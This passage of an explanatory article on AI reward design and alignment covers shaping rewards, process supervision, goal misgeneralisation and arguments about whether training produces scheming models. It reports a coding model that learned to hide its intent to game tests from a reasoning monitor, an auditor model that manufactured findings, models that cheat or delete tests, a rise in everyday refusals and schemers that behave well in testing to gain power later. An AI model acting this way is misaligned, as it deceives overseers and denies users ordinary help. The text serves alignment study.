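| Move from B back to A | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Move from B to G | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total for going straight to G | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Total for moving between A and B for ever | 0 | 2.63 | 0 |

With the simple bonus, moving back and forth earns $0.5/(1-0.81)\approx2.63$, so the best policy never reaches the goal. With the potential-based bonus, each return to A subtracts what the previous move to B added, after discounting. Both totals with this bonus equal those for the task reward alone because the starting state has zero potential.

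Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added bonus preserves the optimal policies in every environment. Someone who knows the environment can make other changes without affecting which policies are optimal, such as lowering the reward for an action that no optimal policy takes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by describing the full set of changes that preserve optimal policies.

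The bonus can still change how an agent learns. Wiewiora (2011) considered learners that keep a running estimate of the future reward for each action in each state. A learner that receives potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as one that receives no bonuses but adds the potentials to its starting estimates. Different starting estimates can matter a lot if training stops before the learner finds an optimal policy.

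Many designers do without the guarantee. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler bonuses. In its experiments with a simulated running humanoid robot, potential-based bonuses sped up learning only slightly, but they were much less sensitive to the choice of weights, which is useful because the weights are hard to choose in advance.

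The guarantee also means that potential-based shaping can't rule out an optimal policy the designer dislikes, because that would require changing which policies are optimal. Suppose the agent could also reach G through another state, C, where it breaks a vase. If the task reward ignores the vase, both routes earn 0.9, and no choice of potentials can make the careful route better. If breaking the vase saved a step, the route through C would be the only optimal policy, with or without shaping. DeepSeek's language-consistency reward had to be the riskier kind of behaviour term, which can change which policies are optimal, because the company wanted readable reasoning even if the model became somewhat less accurate.

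### Rewarding steps or rewarding answers

For language models, the most common way to score behaviour is to rate each step of the reasoning, which researchers call *process supervision* or a *process reward*. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared this with scoring only final answers, using school mathematics problems. The two approaches led to similar rates of wrong answers, and scoring only answers required less labelling. The researchers also reduced the share of correct-answer solutions that contained a reasoning error from 14.0% in the previous best results to 3.4%, but this required either feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated such feedback.

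A year later, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found that scoring steps also led to more correct answers on harder, competition-style problems. They trained one reward model on about 800,000 human ratings of individual steps and another on whether final answers were right. When each model chose the best of 1,860 attempts at each problem, the step-based model chose a correct answer for 78% of the problems and the answer-based model for 72%. However, the researchers used the reward models only to choose among finished answers, not to train the model that wrote them, so that model had no opportunity to learn to exploit mistakes in the ratings.

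DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had tried step-based reward models for DeepSeek-R1 and given up on them. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check for correctness, and using a learned judge to score them encourages the model to game the judge.

Jie Cheng and colleagues traced some of this gaming to the common practice of adding up step scores. A model can then earn more by writing steps that score well even if they don't help solve the problem, much as the bicycle agent earned points without making progress. In their 2025 experiments, training with added-up scores collapsed almost at once. They replaced the sum with the lowest score among the steps still to come, so high-scoring but useless steps couldn't make up for a bad one. This method performed as well as training on correct answers, with about 30% as many training steps.

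Potential-based bonuses would avoid the problem of added-up scores, but they would have no effect in some common set-ups. If later rewards are not discounted, the bonuses for every answer to a given question add up to the same constant, which is minus the question's potential. GRPO subtracts the average score for each question, so this constant cancels out. The bonuses could help only if the algorithm assigned credit to each step separately.

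Scoring a model's reasoning can also make that reasoning less informative. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a second model to monitor a coding model's reasoning and penalised it for stating an intention to game its tests. The coding model could avoid the penalty by no longer revealing the intention in its reasoning, and after a lot of this training it did so while still gaming the tests.

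More recent work has tried to score the conduct of a whole investigation. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 to question other language models and uncover bad behaviour. One score rated how concerning the findings were. Another gave a pass or fail on target models in which the researchers had planted a hidden behaviour. The auditor gamed both scores by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it had not established.

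Rosu and Wang had more success when a judge compared two investigations of the same target. They also had to include targets with nothing planted in them, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. With half of the training devoted to avoiding false alarms, the auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. Its investigations also became more realistic, although the reward had no separate term for realism. As with competition between robots, the designer doesn't have to define good work on an absolute scale, but the comparison still depends on the judge.

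### Rewarding good traits directly

The rewards discussed so far were meant to help with a particular task. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a study OpenAI published in June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues asked whether rewarding traits such as honesty in some situations would improve a model's behaviour in very different ones. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and caution about serious risks. A language model generated conversations that called for these traits in 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for judging the response.

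In one conversation, a user writing about a treatment for Crohn's disease can't find a study the model cited earlier. The criteria require the model to retract the claim plainly, avoid inventing new citations and offer only claims the user can check. They describe qualities of a good answer but don't prescribe its wording, so they leave the model more freedom than a typical reward term for behaviour leaves a robot.

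The researchers replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement-learning data with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one trained for the same amount on the usual data alone. They tested both models on evaluations built separately from the training conversations. In another experiment, all of the new conversations were about health, and the evaluations covered other subjects.

| New conversations | Evaluations | Better than the comparison model | Mean gain, in points |
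|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 domains | All 53 | 44 | 9.1 |
| All 12 domains | The 16 based on data from real use | 14 | 3.6 |
| Health only | 19 on other subjects | 17 | 11.3 |

The health experiment produced the most striking result: the score for good behaviour rose from 0.136 to 0.400 on a test of whether models game impossible coding tasks, although none of the new conversations involved programming. This suggests that good behaviour can spread to other areas, much as reward hacking in code can make a model behave worse elsewhere.

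The conversations alone don't explain the improvement. When the researchers kept them but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions, none of the ten evaluations they checked improved significantly, compared with seven when they rewarded the traits. This is a strong control because it changes the score but not the situations.

Refusals explain part of the change but not most of it. The trained model refused in 23.9% of cases on the alignment evaluations, and the other model in 13.2%. When Jagadeesh and colleagues considered only cases that neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. But its refusals in everyday conversations rose from 1.5% to 2.7%, a drawback for users with ordinary requests.

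The gain was smaller on data from real use, which may be because the trained model had become better at recognising tests or because the comparison model already did well in ordinary situations. The researchers say they can't rule out some effect of test awareness. The trained model did at least as well as the comparison model on tests of science, mathematics, programming and following instructions.

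They also tried to undo the training by teaching the model to give bad medical advice. It got worse at health questions, but its average score on three broader behaviour tests fell by about 0.10, compared with 0.36 for a model trained without any reinforcement learning. That model lacked the usual reinforcement learning as well as the reward for good traits, so the comparison doesn't show that the reward made the difference.

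OpenAI didn't release the data, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, built their own for a replication on open models. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the main results replicated after just 100 training steps. The model showed more of the traits in domains left out of training, did better on alignment tests and was harder to corrupt with prompts that assigned it a harmful persona. On two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Inkling-2-Small, the effects were much weaker.

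Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their generated conversations may not have been good enough for those models, and that newer models have less room to improve. If the models already behaved well, a small gain is no cause for concern, but if the data was the problem, the method depends on conversations that are hard to produce. The method may also work best on OpenAI's own models, since the original study and the successful replication both used them. Three open models are too few to tell which explanation is right.

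Someone also has to choose the traits. OpenAI presents its list as a starting point for research and says that deciding which values AI should have requires wider public deliberation.

### Building caution in before the task

A designer can also put the behaviour term in an earlier stage of training and leave the task's score alone. Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025), in *Focused Skill Discovery*, did this to limit *side effects*, meaning changes to things that the agent was not supposed to affect. Their agents first learned a set of *skills*, short routines such as walking to a place or picking up a tool, without being told what the later task would be. Each skill had a target, and its reward was

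$$r = r_{\text{target}} - \ell$$

where $r_{\text{target}}$ rewards control over the target and $\ell$ is a penalty for changing anything else. The agent then learned the actual task by combining skills and simple moves.

In one small grid world, the agent had to collect resources and walk to a corner. Stepping on any of the three plants there destroyed it. The researchers wanted the plants to survive but gave the agent a reward that ignored them. Agents with focused skills left the plants intact anyway, while agents with ordinary skills collected the reward but did worse on the intended task. The same pattern appeared in a second world, where the agent could leave mud on the floor.

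The form of the penalty for side effects matters. An earlier method encouraged skills with different targets to have the same effects on everything else. Colaço Carr and colleagues point out that a robot arm could satisfy this by knocking over a cup of coffee every time it moved. In their experiments, skills learned by that method damaged plants and left mud behind. Focused skills also stopped working in the mud world when the researchers set the side-effect penalty to zero, even though the reward there took the mud into account.

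The task still gives no reward for sparing the plants. The penalty makes careful routines available when the agent starts learning the task, so careful solutions are among the first it tries. Like Wiewiora's starting estimates, this changes where learning starts, but it favours a particular way of doing the task. If trampling a plant saved a few steps, the discounted reward would be slightly higher for that route, and an agent free to use simple moves could eventually learn it.

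The method also needs a list of the things that can change, such as the state of each plant. A small grid world comes with such a list, but a house or a computer network doesn't. The penalty applies to any change outside the target, even one nobody would mind. The designer no longer has to foresee which side effects a particular task will cause, but still has to decide what belongs on the list and how heavily to penalize each change.

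## Outer alignment: what a correct measure settles and what it leaves open

The agents with focused skills spared the plants even though the plants did not affect their reward, so a flawed measure can still lead to the behaviour its designers want. A learner can also train on a measure that captures exactly what its designers want and still come to pursue something else.

### Two definitions of outer alignment

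Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) named the two problems in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call the performance measure the *base objective*. A trained system may itself be an *optimiser*, meaning that it searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that do well on an objective represented inside it, which they call the *mesa-objective*. *Outer alignment* means closing the gap between the base objective and what the programmers want, and *inner alignment* means closing the gap between the mesa-objective and the base objective.

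Many trained systems have no mesa-objective. They are like a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle because a person designed it to, but doesn't search for ways to do so. These systems can still have an aim in a weaker sense, which the paper calls the *behavioural objective*. This is the goal a system appears to pursue, judging by what it does.

In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), Hubinger proposed a stricter definition of outer alignment than the 2019 one, which compares the measure with a goal. Under the new definition, an objective is outer aligned only if "all models that perform optimally" on it, given perfect training and infinite data, are intent aligned. Roughly, a model is intent aligned if pursuing its behavioural objective without mistakes wouldn't lead to actions that people judge to be bad.

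In a maze from the 2019 paper, an agent earns 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. The programmers want it to reach doors, so the measure meets the 2019 definition. Suppose we add a vase to the corridor. An agent that knocks it over on the way to the door and one that steps round it both earn 1, however long training continues. The measure therefore fails the 2020 definition, because one of these best-scoring policies does something the programmers would object to.

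If the programmers really wanted the agent to reach the door without breaking anything, the measure fails the 2019 definition too, but people rarely state their goals that fully. By the 2020 standard, almost any measure that scores only the result will fail if there is a harmful way to achieve it.

In the paper's own version, every door in training is red and there is no vase. An agent that heads for anything red does perfectly in training, then goes to the wrong objects in a building with blue doors. If "infinite data" means endless mazes with red doors, this agent is optimal and the measure fails. Hubinger's footnote instead requires the model to do best on everything it ever encounters, including after training. The red-seeking agent would then lose points at the first blue door, so it wouldn't count as optimal.

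Readers of the post objected that a model could also score perfectly by memorising the answers to a finite set of examples. If such a model isn't aligned, no measure could satisfy the condition. Extending the set to include every input the model later receives avoids this problem, but then nobody can check the condition before the model is in use.

### Why a correct measure can leave the aim open

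The argument has four steps:

1. A performance measure ranks results.
2. Training applies it to only some of the situations the learner will meet.
3. In those situations, many policies score equally well.
4. So even a measure that ranks every result correctly doesn't determine what the learner will do elsewhere.

The ranking affects the learner only through the scores it receives. Suppose one programmer rewards reaching a door and another rewards reaching something red. If all the doors in training are red and nothing else is, every attempt earns the same reward from both. With the same starting weights and random numbers, the two programmers end up with identical networks, even though only one of them used the right measure.

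A measure may also give no sensible score for an unfamiliar result. A programmer who rewards reaching doors may never have decided whether a door painted on a wall counts. Hubinger concedes that outer alignment starts to break down as a concept when the reward isn't well defined over the whole world.

Limited coverage is hard to avoid, even for an agent that never stops learning. Further learning can cover the missing situations, but sometimes only after the agent has done damage. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes such an agent, which earned reward by chopping down trees. The trees grew back faster when more of them were standing. While the agent was unskilled, getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Once it was skilled, it usually cut down every tree, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to leave enough standing.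 When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out permanently.

Ties between policies can be exact. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, give an example from a standard model of epidemics, where $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, nearly everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow at the rate

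$$\beta - \frac{1}{D}$$

Early case counts determine this difference but not either number on its own. For example, $\beta=0.3$ with $D=10$ and $\beta=0.7$ with $D=2$ both give growth of 0.2 per day. In the same model, the share of people infected at the peak is about $1-(1+\ln \beta D)/(\beta D)$, which is 30% for the first pair and 4.5% for the second. A learner that has seen only the early weeks can't tell which forecast is right.

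Training can settle on a policy that scores slightly below the best, because it stops short of perfection. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) considers a *proxy goal*, which calls for the same behaviour as the intended goal in most training situations. Suppose total reward runs from 0 to 1 and the two goals call for different behaviour in 1% of training situations. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most 0.01 on average, so a training process that only gets within 0.01 of the best score could settle on it. If the goals call for different behaviour in every situation after training, that policy could fail every time. The paper's theorem shows that this can happen, but not how likely it is.

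The conclusion follows, but it doesn't imply that training will produce an unintended policy. Where the measure doesn't determine behaviour, the architecture, the starting point and chance do, and they may well favour the intended policy.

### Fifty networks that differed only in a random seed

*Underspecification* means that many different solutions score equally well. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues tested how much this matters for image recognition by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on the same ImageNet photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. The researchers then tested all 50 on ordinary photographs, heavily altered ones, and ObjectNet, a set that shows familiar objects in varied settings.

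| Test | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

The networks' accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and their accuracy on ordinary images gave little indication of which would do best on pixelated ones. But pixelation lowered accuracy for all of them, by an average of 56 points. That drop was much larger than the differences between networks, and changing the seed can't explain it. The architecture and the data may have led every network to the same fragile solution. An experiment that varies only the seed can't reveal good solutions that none of the runs find, and D'Amour and colleagues describe their method as conservative.

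A larger network with much more training data did better on every test, but its accuracy on images with altered contrast still had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, compared with 0.1 on ordinary images.

They found wider differences in the language model BERT. They trained it from scratch five times, then adapted each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. They then checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to a sentence about a man or one about a woman, and did the same for other jobs. The correlation between these ratings and the actual share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models, so models with similar test scores relied on gender to very different degrees.

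More ordinary testing wouldn't have helped to choose between them. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, conclude that accuracy on familiar data can't identify the model that will do best on different data without further assumptions. They trained several image models constrained to use different visual features, and the models still gave the same answers on most of the familiar data.

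### The coin at the end of the level

These models gave wrong answers, but they weren't pursuing anything. In the corresponding failure for agents, *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent behaves as intended in training but competently pursues something else in new situations. Langosco, Koch and colleagues first demonstrated this experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

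Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past it to the end of the level.

A success rate alone could hide this. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a similar agent trained on 100,000 levels still got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. But a baseline agent, used to estimate how often an agent would pick up the coin in passing, got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's skill at staying alive could explain the small difference.

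The reward in CoinRun was correct, since only the coin earned points. Unlike D'Amour and colleagues' networks, the agents failed in the same way with different random seeds, so something about the network or the training method, rather than chance, made running right easier to learn than going to the coin.

It is harder to say exactly what the agent was pursuing, because even in a system this small, the answer depends on which part one examines. The training method used an *actor*, which chooses moves, and a *critic*, which predicts future reward. The critic gave its highest values when the agent stood beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the actor moved the agent straight through it in all 114 cases.

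Shah and colleagues avoid this difficulty by defining goals through behaviour, without requiring the system to represent or desire anything. They require it to be capable of the intended task, so that plain incompetence doesn't count. In one of their examples, which involves no reinforcement learning, they gave Gopher, a large language model from 2021, ten worked dialogues in which the model asked for the values of two unknowns and then evaluated an expression. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?"

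### What decides the aim

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of cases, so colour mattered more than shape. In a larger study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually mattered more than colour. The studies used different objects and training set-ups, so neither result gives a general rule about which feature an agent will follow.

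Brown and Young trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Most of the agents then trained further with another object. The researchers put each agent in new mazes with two objects, covering all 276 possible pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. Nothing in the training required consistent choices between unfamiliar objects, but a single score for each object predicted the more common choice in about 90% of the pairs that were not used to calculate the scores.

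After the second stage of training, agents often still favoured features of the first object, even when the second object didn't have them. If an agent trained on a red cross and then a red ring, its preference for red grew, and it learned to value rings less than it would have without the shared colour. This is expected from policy-gradient training, where updates become small once failures are rare. An agent that already goes to red things seldom fails to reach a red ring, so the reward has little effect on how it treats the shape. Swapping the two stages could therefore change the final preferences considerably.

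### Training on the situations that tell goals apart

If coverage is the problem, the obvious remedy is to add training situations where the intended goal and the proxy lead to different behaviour. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved results. The share needed varies between tasks. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' three maze games, ordinary training needed about 10% in two and 1% in the third.

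A designer who hasn't thought of the proxy won't know which situations to include, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues let an adversary choose them. The adversary looks for levels with high *regret*, which is the difference between the best possible score and the agent's score:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is a level and $V$ is the expected total reward. If a mouse always runs to the top-left corner, where the cheese usually is, it has high regret in any level where the cheese is somewhere else. The adversary then selects more of those levels until the mouse learns to look for the cheese.

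In theory, this solves the problem. If the agent can see which level it is in, the best policy has zero regret in every level. A policy whose worst-case regret is at most 0.01 therefore scores within 0.01 of the best possible score in every level, so it can't fail badly under any mixture of levels. The guarantee holds because the adversary can bring any possible level into training, which makes the second step of the argument false.

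Real adversaries are weaker. The best version could make small edits to levels and was given the highest achievable score in each. The agent trained with it learned the intended goal in all three games, even when only 0.001% of the original levels distinguished the goals. But the researchers had to calculate those scores with a separate program. When the same method estimated them from the agent's past scores, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complex game. If none of the original levels distinguished the goals, the adversary could help only if its edits could create a level that did.

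The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels it finds. If it isn't, the adversary will select exactly those levels and train the agent to behave wrongly in them.

### Telling a wrong measure from a wrong aim

A measure and a learned aim can each be right or wrong, judged by what the designers wanted.

| | Learned aim right | Learned aim wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Measure right | CoinRun agents trained with many coins in random places usually go for the coin | CoinRun agents trained with the coin always at the end run past it |
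| Measure wrong | Agents with focused skills spare the plants, though the reward ignores them | The CoastRunners boat circles a lagoon instead of racing |

The boat and the CoinRun agent both competently do something nobody wanted, but the boat gets a high reward while doing it and the CoinRun agent gets a low one. They also need different remedies. Random coin positions help the CoinRun agent, but more races with the same points would only make the boat better at circling. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that using the in-game score as the reward was standard practice at the time, so the boat's designers had inherited a measure that somebody else had written for human players.

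The table doesn't show what the boat's aim was. It could have been points in general or that particular circuit. To find out, one would have to move the targets and see whether the boat followed them.

Suppose a programmer wants an agent to reach doors and trains it with red doors, but it later goes to a red lamp. If the programmer rewarded reaching doors, the measure was right and the agent learned the wrong aim, which is inner misalignment. If the reward was for reaching red things, the agent's aim matched the wrong measure, which is outer misalignment. The network is the same in both cases. Examining it alone can't settle which label applies, because the labels also depend on the measure and the programmer's intention.

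### Whether a learner pursues its reward

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) against thinking of an agent trained with policy-gradient methods as trying to maximise its reward. Turner calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably prefers getting the reward to completing the task when it can have only one.

Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and each press makes similar actions more likely in similar situations. The robot learns to recognise rubbish and put it away. If the robot later discovers the button, it has no obvious reason to press it, because training has never strengthened decisions aimed at getting the button pressed.

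Training selects for high reward, but Turner argues that this does not favour agents that seek reward over agents that seek something else that always accompanies it. If the one place that earns reward is also the only red thing in sight, training favours agents that head for that place, or for anything red, just as much as agents that seek reward. This applies the third step of the earlier argument to reward itself.

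One of Shah and colleagues' experiments fits this view. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to follow an expert that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and received repeated penalties. The agent's observations included its past rewards, so a reward optimiser could have noticed the penalties and tried another order.

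Turner's point wasn't entirely new. Hubinger and colleagues had already said that programmers don't directly specify the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective performed well in training. Other researchers replied to Turner with a more serious objection, that a score rarely matches the task perfectly. If a human judge is sometimes wrong, a policy that aims at the judge's approval will score slightly higher than one that aims at the task, and training should gradually favour it.

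We can use the earlier calculation for shortcuts to estimate how gradually the approval-seeking policy would take over. If the judge's mistakes give that policy a lead of 0.01 in average reward, instead of the shortcut's 0.2, it would need about 5,400 steps to reach 50% if it starts at 1%, and about 50,000 if it starts at 0.1%. So both Turner and the critics could be right, Turner about short training runs and the critics about long ones.

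The starting share is probably higher in a language model than in a robot with random weights, because the language model's training text discusses rewards and AI systems that seek them. Turner accepts this in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target* and now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. But he also argues that a model that writes the expected test answers into its code is finding an unintended solution to a task, which is different from valuing the reward signal. One reader replied that a model that aims to "solve the task" could be unsafe for much the same reasons, since its idea of the task may be closer to what earns reward than to what people intended.

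### Whether to divide the problem in two

Turner also objects to dividing alignment into an outer and an inner problem. *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two* (2023), a short notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), summarises the argument. A common strategy is to write a loss function that very accurately captures what people want, train an AI on it, and get the AI to care only about that objective. Turner argues that each step involves either a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption.

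The example of the two programmers and their red doors gives some support to this. A measure that is safe to maximise would have to rank even results that never occur in training. Those rankings have no effect on the network, so effort spent on them is wasted unless training reaches those situations. A reward can also be useful without describing what people value. A shaping bonus for moving towards a goal can teach an agent to reach it, although nobody values the movement itself. Turner thinks designers should ask which ways of thinking a reward will strengthen, instead of looking for an objective that would be safe to maximise.

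This is a good objection to the view that both problems must be solved, but the definitions don't imply that. *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* presents solving both as sufficient to solve the larger problem, though there may be other ways to solve it. Hubinger and colleagues likewise wrote in 2019 that inner alignment might be unnecessary if designers could prevent mesa-optimisers from arising.

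The division is more convincing as a way to locate a failure. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes models that learn undesired behaviour because a faulty reward favoured it from models that cheat on a task given in a prompt. The two often occur together, but one can occur without the other, and they need different remedies. Suppose a deployed coding assistant deletes a failing test. If deleting tests earned reward in training, the developer should fix the reward first, because more training on the same measure would strengthen the habit. If it never did, the reward may be fine, and the developer should look for situations that training left out.

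## Predicting which solution training will find

A developer who suspects that a model has learned the wrong aim needs some idea of what that aim might be to choose situations that test for it. Examining the training process can narrow the possibilities, since a motive usually gains influence only if it leads to behaviour that training reinforces.

### Motives that cause their own retention

In December 2025, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used this idea to build the *behavioural selection model*. It treats a trained system's decisions as the combined effect of many *cognitive patterns*, computations inside the network that influence its actions. One pattern might be "if there is rubbish ahead, grab it". A *motive* is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to a particular result. The term does not imply feelings, and the result can be as simple as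 every opening bracket being closed.

Mallen traces how a motive gains influence by drawing a causal graph, with an arrow from each event to the events it causes. For a coding agent, the main path runs like this:

action → tests pass → higher reward → the motive gains influence → it shapes behaviour after release → long-term effects

Another path to reward goes through the score a reward model gives the code. To assess a motive, one finds its aim on the graph and asks whether a competent agent pursuing that aim would also cause training to strengthen the motive.

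Which motive training strengthens can depend on what the agent can do. Suppose the agent wants the reward recorded in a log file to be high. If it can edit the file without changing the reward used in training, the edit does not strengthen that motive. If it can raise the recorded number only by passing the tests, training strengthens the motive as much as it would strengthen a wish to pass them.

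Models with at least three kinds of motive can earn the highest possible reward. A *reward-seeker* aims at the reward itself. A *schemer* wants something beyond the end of training, such as long-term power, and earns reward so that it will still have influence after release. A model with a mixture of narrow drives has a suitable habit for each kind of training task and needs no overall aim. The table shows how Mallen expects the three to differ outside ordinary training.

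| Motive | In a test that openly rewards bad behaviour | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Takes the reward, even if developers will then retrain it | Probably follows whatever scoring it expects |
| Scheming | Tends to behave well to protect its chance of release | Tries to gain power |
| Narrow drives | Depends on which drives the test triggers | Depends on the drives, and may resemble training |

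Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that some motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. For example, an agent could care directly about whether training strengthens it, and would then turn down a reward that was likely to get it retrained.

The motive developers intend may not belong on the list. If some of a coding agent's tests are wrong, an agent that refuses to satisfy them gets slightly less reward than one that satisfies every test. As with the fallible judge discussed earlier, the intended motive could survive a short training run, but training selects against it.

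When several motives earn the same reward, the graph doesn't show which one training will produce. Mallen compares predicting the result to Bayesian inference, with the reward as the evidence and a prior that includes everything else that makes one motive more likely than another. Different parts of this prior favour different motives. A single general motive may need fewer parameters than a long list of drives, which would favour reward-seeking and scheming. Narrow drives produce an action without a separate step to compute its effect on reward, so they have an advantage if training favours fast computation. Pretraining on human text, along with documents that describe how the model should behave, could favour the intended motive.

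The prior still seems to matter a great deal in current models. Mallen thinks many of them finish reinforcement learning without learning to game the training task in ways that would have earned reward, because they never tried those ways.

### Where the graph stops helping

A graph of rewards during training leaves out *reflection*, which Mallen considers a serious omission. A capable system might think about its own motives and revise them, or pass conclusions to other copies of itself through a shared memory. Culture similarly shaped many human motives after natural selection had produced the underlying drives. Mallen says reflection might be the main cause of AI motives.

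Training can also be *path-dependent*, meaning each change depends on the ones before it. An agent caught using a crude cheat early on might stop exploring cheats altogether and never find a subtle one that would have earned more reward. A graph of one typical training task can't represent this history.

A third limit comes from developers, who test a model, adjust the training and try again. Suppose 80 of 100 candidate models have the intended motive, 10 seek reward and 10 scheme. A round of testing catches 90% of the reward-seekers and 20% of the schemers, which leaves 80 good models, one reward-seeker and eight schemers. The tests have removed more than half of the bad models, but eight of the nine bad models left are schemers. The numbers are invented and better tests would change the result, but the example illustrates why Mallen thinks repeated adjustment could favour either the intended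 motive or a well-hidden schemer.

Even a correct forecast of behaviour can leave the motive unclear. If training penalises an honest agent for refusing to satisfy a wrong test, the agent might come to value passing tests, or it might come to believe that its developers want the wrong test passed. Both changes produce the same code, but an agent with the mistaken belief would stop writing it if the developers corrected that belief.

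### Counting motives

One common argument tries to supply the missing prior by counting. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined it in a long report on scheming in 2023. In its strict form, it has three premises:

1. A great many long-term goals would lead a capable model to scheme, and all of them earn high reward in training.
2. Far fewer motives earn high reward in any other way.
3. Training is about equally likely to arrive at any motive that earns high reward.

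Scheming would then be by far the most likely outcome. The first two premises only describe what is possible, while the third supplies the *measure*, the rule that turns a count of possibilities into probabilities. Carlsmith doubted that anyone could justify the third premise and gave more weight to a looser version of the argument, in which the many ways to scheme are a reason to take scheming seriously unless something counts against it. Carlsmith estimated the probability of scheming at about 25% for goal-directed AI that is sophisticated enough to scheme and trained with standard methods.

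In 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. Of all the functions that fit the 64 training inputs in Mingard and colleagues' experiment, only one in 220 billion gets at least 58 of the other 64 right. Real networks do far better than those odds on simple targets, so training can't be equally likely to find every function that fits.

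The measure matters a lot. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 scheming motives, one reward-seeking motive and one intended motive all earn the highest reward.

| Measure | Chance of scheming |
|---|---|
| Every motive is equally likely | 99.8% |
| Each of the three kinds is equally likely | 33% |
| Each extra exact setting halves the chance, and a scheming motive needs 8 more than the others | 66% |
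| The same, but a scheming motive needs 12 more | 11% |

Evan Hubinger was among those who replied to Belrose and Pope that the count should cover the programs or weight settings that produce a behaviour, not the behaviours themselves. Memorised solutions then make up less of the count because each needs many exact settings, so the argument no longer predicts that networks fail to learn. The same is not necessarily true of scheming. A schemer has to reason about its training, but a capable model may already be able to do this for other purposes, and a simple long-term goal might need few additional exact settings.

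Networks do well on new examples that resemble their training data, which is good evidence against a uniform measure. But this comparison with ordinary generalisation isn't evidence against scheming in particular, because a schemer would also do well on those examples.

Belrose and Pope also object that counting goals assumes a network has a separate part that could hold any one of them. This objection is harder to answer by changing the measure than their first. If a network's apparent aim is instead the sum of many habits, the listed goals may not be the alternatives that training selects among. In that case, the mixture of narrow drives would be a better starting assumption.

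Even counting weight settings doesn't quite predict which solution training will find. *Models don't get reward* points out that gradient descent tends to end at the bottom of large basins, regions of weight settings from which training flows towards the same solution. In reinforcement learning, the data also changes as the agent does. To settle the dispute, we would need the probability that a particular training process, from a particular start, ends with each motive. Nobody can find this probability by listing goals, but an experimenter can choose the starting mixture and see how training changes it.

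### A starting mixture that the experimenters chose

Jou Barzdukas and colleagues did this in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They wrote responses to multiple-choice science questions for two invented characters, Alice and Bob. Each question was labelled "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Alice answered A questions correctly and refused B questions, and Bob did the reverse. Each response began with the character's name, which identified the policy the model was following.

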